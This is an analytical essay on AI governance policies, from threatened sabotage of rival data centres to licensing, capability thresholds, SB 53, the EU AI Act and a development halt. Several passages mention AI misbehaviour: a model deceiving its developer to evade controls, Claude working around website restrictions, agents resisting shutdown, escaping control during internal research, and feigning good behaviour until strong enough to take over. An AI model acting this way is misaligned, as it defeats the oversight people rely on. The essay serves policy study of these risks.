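Policies, like forecasts, depend on assumptions about AI, although supporters of a policy seldom list its assumptions. If future AI could behave in any way, the safest policies are those that require no knowledge of the systems, most obviously not building them. If its behaviour is constrained, it makes more sense to test systems or design them differently, but these policies are only as reliable as the constraints they depend on.

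| Policy | What it assumes about AI | Its case if AI is constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to development | Nobody can make much more capable systems safe in time | Weaker if it rests on "anything could happen", but not if it rests on the permanence of failure |
| Sabotage as deterrence | A small lead could become decisive, and rivals can find and damage large projects | Much weaker if gains are gradual |
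| Licensing | Examiners can tell a dangerous model from a safe one | Stronger |
| Capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities appear in tests before they do harm | Stronger if gains are gradual |
| Limits on access and permissions | People can enforce limits from outside the system | About the same |
| Limits on properties | Much of the danger comes from a few features that developers can leave out | Much stronger |
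| Resilience | Society can survive the harm and repair it | About the same |

### Sabotage and the fear of a decisive lead

Governments might try to stop dangerous AI projects abroad by threatening to damage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and might get everyone killed if it didn't. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps starting with spying and secret tampering, then moving on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and firing missiles as a last resort. Building underground would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach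 several hundred billion dollars. Since every state can foresee this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from racing.

The strategy treats AI's capabilities as open-ended, since it assumes that a lead could quickly become overwhelming. But it also relies on frontier AI being constrained by its need for huge data centres, which rivals can find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, points out that each project's security has to be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough to let rival states see in and break in.

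Pruet and colleagues explain why the speed of gains from more computing power matters. They imagine two nations, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The lagging nation has little reason to attack if the gains are gradual, since it can live with the leader's advantage, but it has a much stronger reason to strike before the gains arrive if they are abrupt and decisive.

Suppose an attack would cost the lagging state 30, succeed with probability 0.6 and, if it succeeded, avert a loss of 100. Let q be the probability that the leader would otherwise gain a decisive lead. Waiting costs 100q on average. Attacking costs 30, plus 40q for the cases in which it fails. Attacking is therefore better only if q is above 0.5. More generally, for an attack with cost c, probability of success s and avertable loss L, the condition is

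q > c / (sL)

The lagging state acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. If its officials put q at 0.55, they expect to gain 3 by attacking. If the true figure is 0.1, attacking leaves them 24 worse off on average. A government that applied maximin to the question of the lead would attack however small q was, because in the worse case attacking costs 70 on average and waiting costs 100. Officials who hear that AI could do anything may also raise their estimate of q without any new evidence. The premise that AI is unconstrained can therefore help cause a war, even though people usually offer it as a reason for caution.

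Some danger remains even if progress is gradual. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps, in which a move looks attractive unless a planner looks far enough ahead. For example, a supply plan might go well for seven steps and collapse at the eighth. A side that plans only seven steps ahead would fall into this trap, which an opponent that plans eight steps ahead could set. A small improvement in planning could therefore have a sudden effect on the battlefield.

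In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), several contributors give reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive or that threats would keep the peace. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. If so, the lagging state has less to lose by waiting. With the other figures unchanged, attacking is never worthwhile once the loss it could avert falls below 50. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which mutual threats between great powers would do little to prevent.

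Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a first strike could provoke a war even if the strike is technically impossible. He lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more rewarding. These methods can work against each other. Hiding a data centre makes it harder to hit, but rivals must then guess what is inside. Threatening retaliation is a weak deterrent to secret sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

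The contributors disagree about how fast AI development should go. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He also calls for verification, so both arguments support letting rivals see more of each other's progress, which governments can do without speeding up the race.

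Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could make an attack by a rival less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but a rival may fear one anyway. To feel threatened, the rival has to believe that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it against the rival. Suppose the rival gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The combined chance is 51%. If reassurance lowers only the last figure to 70%, the combined chance falls to 45%. Partial reassurance would therefore prevent an attack if the rival's threshold for attacking lies between 45% and 51%.

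A country's promise to its rivals has to be credible, which is difficult. A promise that a country would keep today may look much less binding once that country has overwhelming power, and a later government may have different aims. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. One measure Patell and Guest consider is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that describe how a model should behave. The AI's disposition would then serve as a diplomatic guarantee. But the rival would need some way to check that training had produced the disposition, and the owner could later train it away.

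The risk of escalation is a stronger argument against sabotage than any of these. If the attack in the example also carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war with a harm of 1,000, its expected harm would rise from 30 to 80. The most it can prevent on average is 60, so no belief about AI would justify it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prefer cyberattacks, put data centres far from cities and agree in advance on what each step of escalation means. These precautions would make escalation less likely, but that would also make sabotage more tempting.

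### Thresholds and licences

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Such thresholds only make sense if AI passes through measurable stages before becoming dangerous. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the fastest recent estimate, and a company tests its models every six months. Task length would then grow about 2.8-fold between tests, so the company should set its threshold at about a third of the dangerous level. If abilities can jump a hundredfold without warning, no reasonable margin is wide enough. Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly assumes there will be no such jumps, and every threshold policy depends on a similar assumption.

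Under a licensing system, a developer needs approval before it can release a model or use it for some purpose. If AI could do anything, passing a test would be no evidence of how a model would behave after approval, and the regulator would have no basis for granting one application and refusing another. Evidence that training gives models lasting dispositions supports using tests to decide. But Bellot and colleagues' proof suggests that a licence should cover a stated use rather than the model in general, because past behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent will act in surroundings that the examiners can't describe. A model licensed to answer patients' questions would need a new examination before it ran a hospital's drug supply.

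Licences that apply only at release also come too late for some dangers. Companies first use their newest models internally, including for AI research. If a model escaped human control during that work, it would do so before the company had applied for a licence.

### Limits on what developers build

Other proposals target the features that make AI dangerous rather than capability in general. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It uses the name "Property X" for a cluster of features that includes acting like an agent, planning far ahead and understanding one's power to influence events. It compares AI to electricity generation, with capability as the total output and Property X as the carbon emissions. A country can reduce the harm by using less power, capturing the carbon or switching to cleaner sources. The AI equivalents are to cap capability,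 learn to align dangerous systems, or build capable systems with little Property X.

Matteucci and colleagues' ratings show that a more impressive system doesn't necessarily have more of the property. They gave AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures very well, a rating of none or low. Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, got a medium rating, and Gato, a much less impressive system that handled many kinds of task, got a high one. They expected other experts to give similar ratings, but acknowledged that nobody had defined the property well enough to measure it.

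Turner and colleagues found in theory that agents tend to keep their options open. This tendency disappears in agents that care only about their next step, so limiting how far ahead a system plans should remove one reason for it to resist shutdown, whatever its final goal. Policymakers could use this result only if they thought some properties of AI could be relied on.

The ratings have held up less well. Matteucci and colleagues rated ChatGPT low to medium because it had no agency, but developers have since turned models of that kind into agents. A model's harmless rating may not hold once the model becomes part of an agent, so a regulator has to examine the whole system. The policy would also now mean giving up more of AI's benefits. Matteucci and colleagues thought that systems with little Property X could provide most of those benefits, with losses mainly in long-term planning, military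 operations and autonomous scientific discovery. But autonomous work in mathematics and software is now among the most valuable things AI does.

Researchers have since traced the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposed leaving out or limiting at least one of them. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but would pose little risk of taking over because it could only drive. Developers can choose which of the three to leave out or limit, and this approach doesn't require anyone to settle what an AI's goals are.

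Developers can limit a system's autonomy by confining it to a closed computing environment, its intelligence by using the weakest model that can do the job, and its generality by removing dangerous subjects from what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after pretraining did. Removing knowledge from a finished model is less reliable. Casper and colleagues reported that even the best methods designed to resist tampering failed after a few hundred steps of retraining. A company could also undo a limit by connecting a narrow autonomous system to a general one that lacks autonomy, since the combination may have all three properties.

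Limits on access and permissions depend less on what the system is like. If an agent can spend no more than $1,000 a day, it can spend no more than $7,000 a week, whatever its goals, provided it can't get round the cap. Because Claude has worked around restrictions on real websites, the bank should enforce the cap rather than leave it to the agent's instructions. Access limits are useful whether or not the premise is true, though a superintelligence might find a way past limits that hold today's agents. Requiring permission for important experiments, as in Luuk's model, would slow such a system without stopping it.

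### Resilience

Resilience policies prepare society to withstand harm that nobody has prevented. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for known pathogens, software makers can repair flaws faster, and firms can share reports of serious incidents. A screening company doesn't have to know which model designed a virus or why. Kapoor and Narayanan favour this approach, and Fearon's fear of widely available weapons supports it too.

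The need is greatest where prevention only delays misuse. Models that anyone can download are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and users can remove their safeguards. Keeping a dangerous ability out of the public versions of a closed model therefore gives defenders perhaps a year before attackers have it anyway.

How much this helps depends on whether defenders use the time. Suppose attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly published software flaw and a hospital needs 30 days to repair it, leaving the hospital exposed for 20 days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to 10 days, but if only the attackers adopt AI, it rises to 25. The balance may be worse in biology. MIRI's team is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. Resilience also depends on people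 remaining in charge and being able to rebuild, so it offers little protection against a superintelligence that has already taken control.

### What current laws assume

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It doesn't require approval before release, but the largest of these developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law therefore treats a model's dispositions as something people can observe and learn from.

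The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, if necessary by having a model withdrawn. The accompanying code of practice also covers a model's propensities and surroundings. This approach is close to the view that AI is constrained but may well be unsafe.

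Both laws use computation as a stand-in for danger because developers can estimate it before training starts. Computation becomes a worse stand-in as methods improve. If each year's methods needed a third of the previous year's computation to reach the same ability, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train with about 10²⁵ two years later. Tests of ability and disposition would have to identify dangerous models that fall below a computation threshold.

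Congress had passed none of the three main federal AI proposals by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Two Republican congressmen proposed it in July to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. Their version relied on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by the size of the developer. The Democrat Lori Trahan's revision in November made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.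 The revision also added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Like Pruet and colleagues, the bill treats the problem mainly as a lack of information.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Of the three proposals, the Act depends most on examiners being able to predict a model's behaviour from tests.

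The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors' outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes fines and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could notice dangers that a check at release would miss, and the limit would help if gains threatened to become abrupt. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

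Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. They will also face a rival draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

California may move sooner. On 7 December its legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 11, which would impose a moratorium. A third bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. It could also limit the speed of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the text for *RTFB* (2026), endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. The bill targets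 the process most likely to turn gradual gains into abrupt ones, and it doesn't assume that AI's abilities are unlimited. Restricting that process could also give rival states less reason to attack, provided they believed that companies were complying.

### The case for a halt

Some people argue for a halt because nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. That argument fails if AI is constrained, and even if AI isn't, ignorance doesn't show that disaster is likely. MIRI argues that AI would have the wrong goals, not that its goals are unknown, and evidence that training follows regular patterns doesn't refute this.

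MIRI's team wants governments to start by building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous projects. Governments would at some point use it to halt frontier development worldwide until researchers had good grounds for confidence, which could take decades. The team judges the risk of losing control to be low under a halt, medium under mutual threats of sabotage, and high under light regulation or an American race for dominance. It rates the risk of a lasting bad political order, such as a global dictatorship, as medium even under a halt. These ratings are judgements, and the low rating assumes that the halt works.

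Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would halt AI development. Armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. This is a serious objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to an off switch, which is meant to let countries verify that the others have stopped. An off switch could also be worth building for people who think a halt is probably unnecessary. If it cost 1 unit to build and would avert a loss of 60 units in an emergency, it would be worth building if the chance of such an emergency were above 1.7%.

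The best argument against trusting constraints is that those observed in today's systems may fail in the first system where failure can't be undone. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a moratorium, make the same point about AI that improves itself. People can't repeatedly test the later stages of self-improvement at full scale without risking disaster, and if they lose control, they may be unable to regain it.

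Suppose researchers study 50 systems and a constraint holds in all of them. By the small-sample rule that forecasters can use for unlisted outcomes, the chance that it fails in the next similar system is 1/52, or about 2%. If there is also a 10% chance that the first superintelligence differs from all 50 in some way that matters, and the constraint would then fail half the time, the overall risk is 6.7%. Studying 500 systems instead of 50 lowers it only to 5.2%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possible difference. That is about 17,000 times the risk of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton was prepared to accept before the first atomic test, which was about three in a million.

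The argument doesn't depend on the figures, which are invented. More evidence of the same kind can't settle whether a new kind of system will behave the same way. Researchers would have to find out why the constraint holds, or approach superintelligence in steps small enough for failures to show up while people can still correct them. Small steps would work well against clumsy failures, but less well against a system that behaved properly until it was strong enough to win, because the early steps would look fine.

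The argument also applies to the end of a halt. Whenever development resumes, some system will be the first whose failure would be permanent. A halt is therefore only as useful as the research done during it. Much of what people know about how training shapes behaviour came from experiments on the most capable models of the time. During a halt, researchers could still study existing models and might learn why the models' dispositions persist or fail, but they could not observe the next generation, where they most need to know whether the pattern continues.
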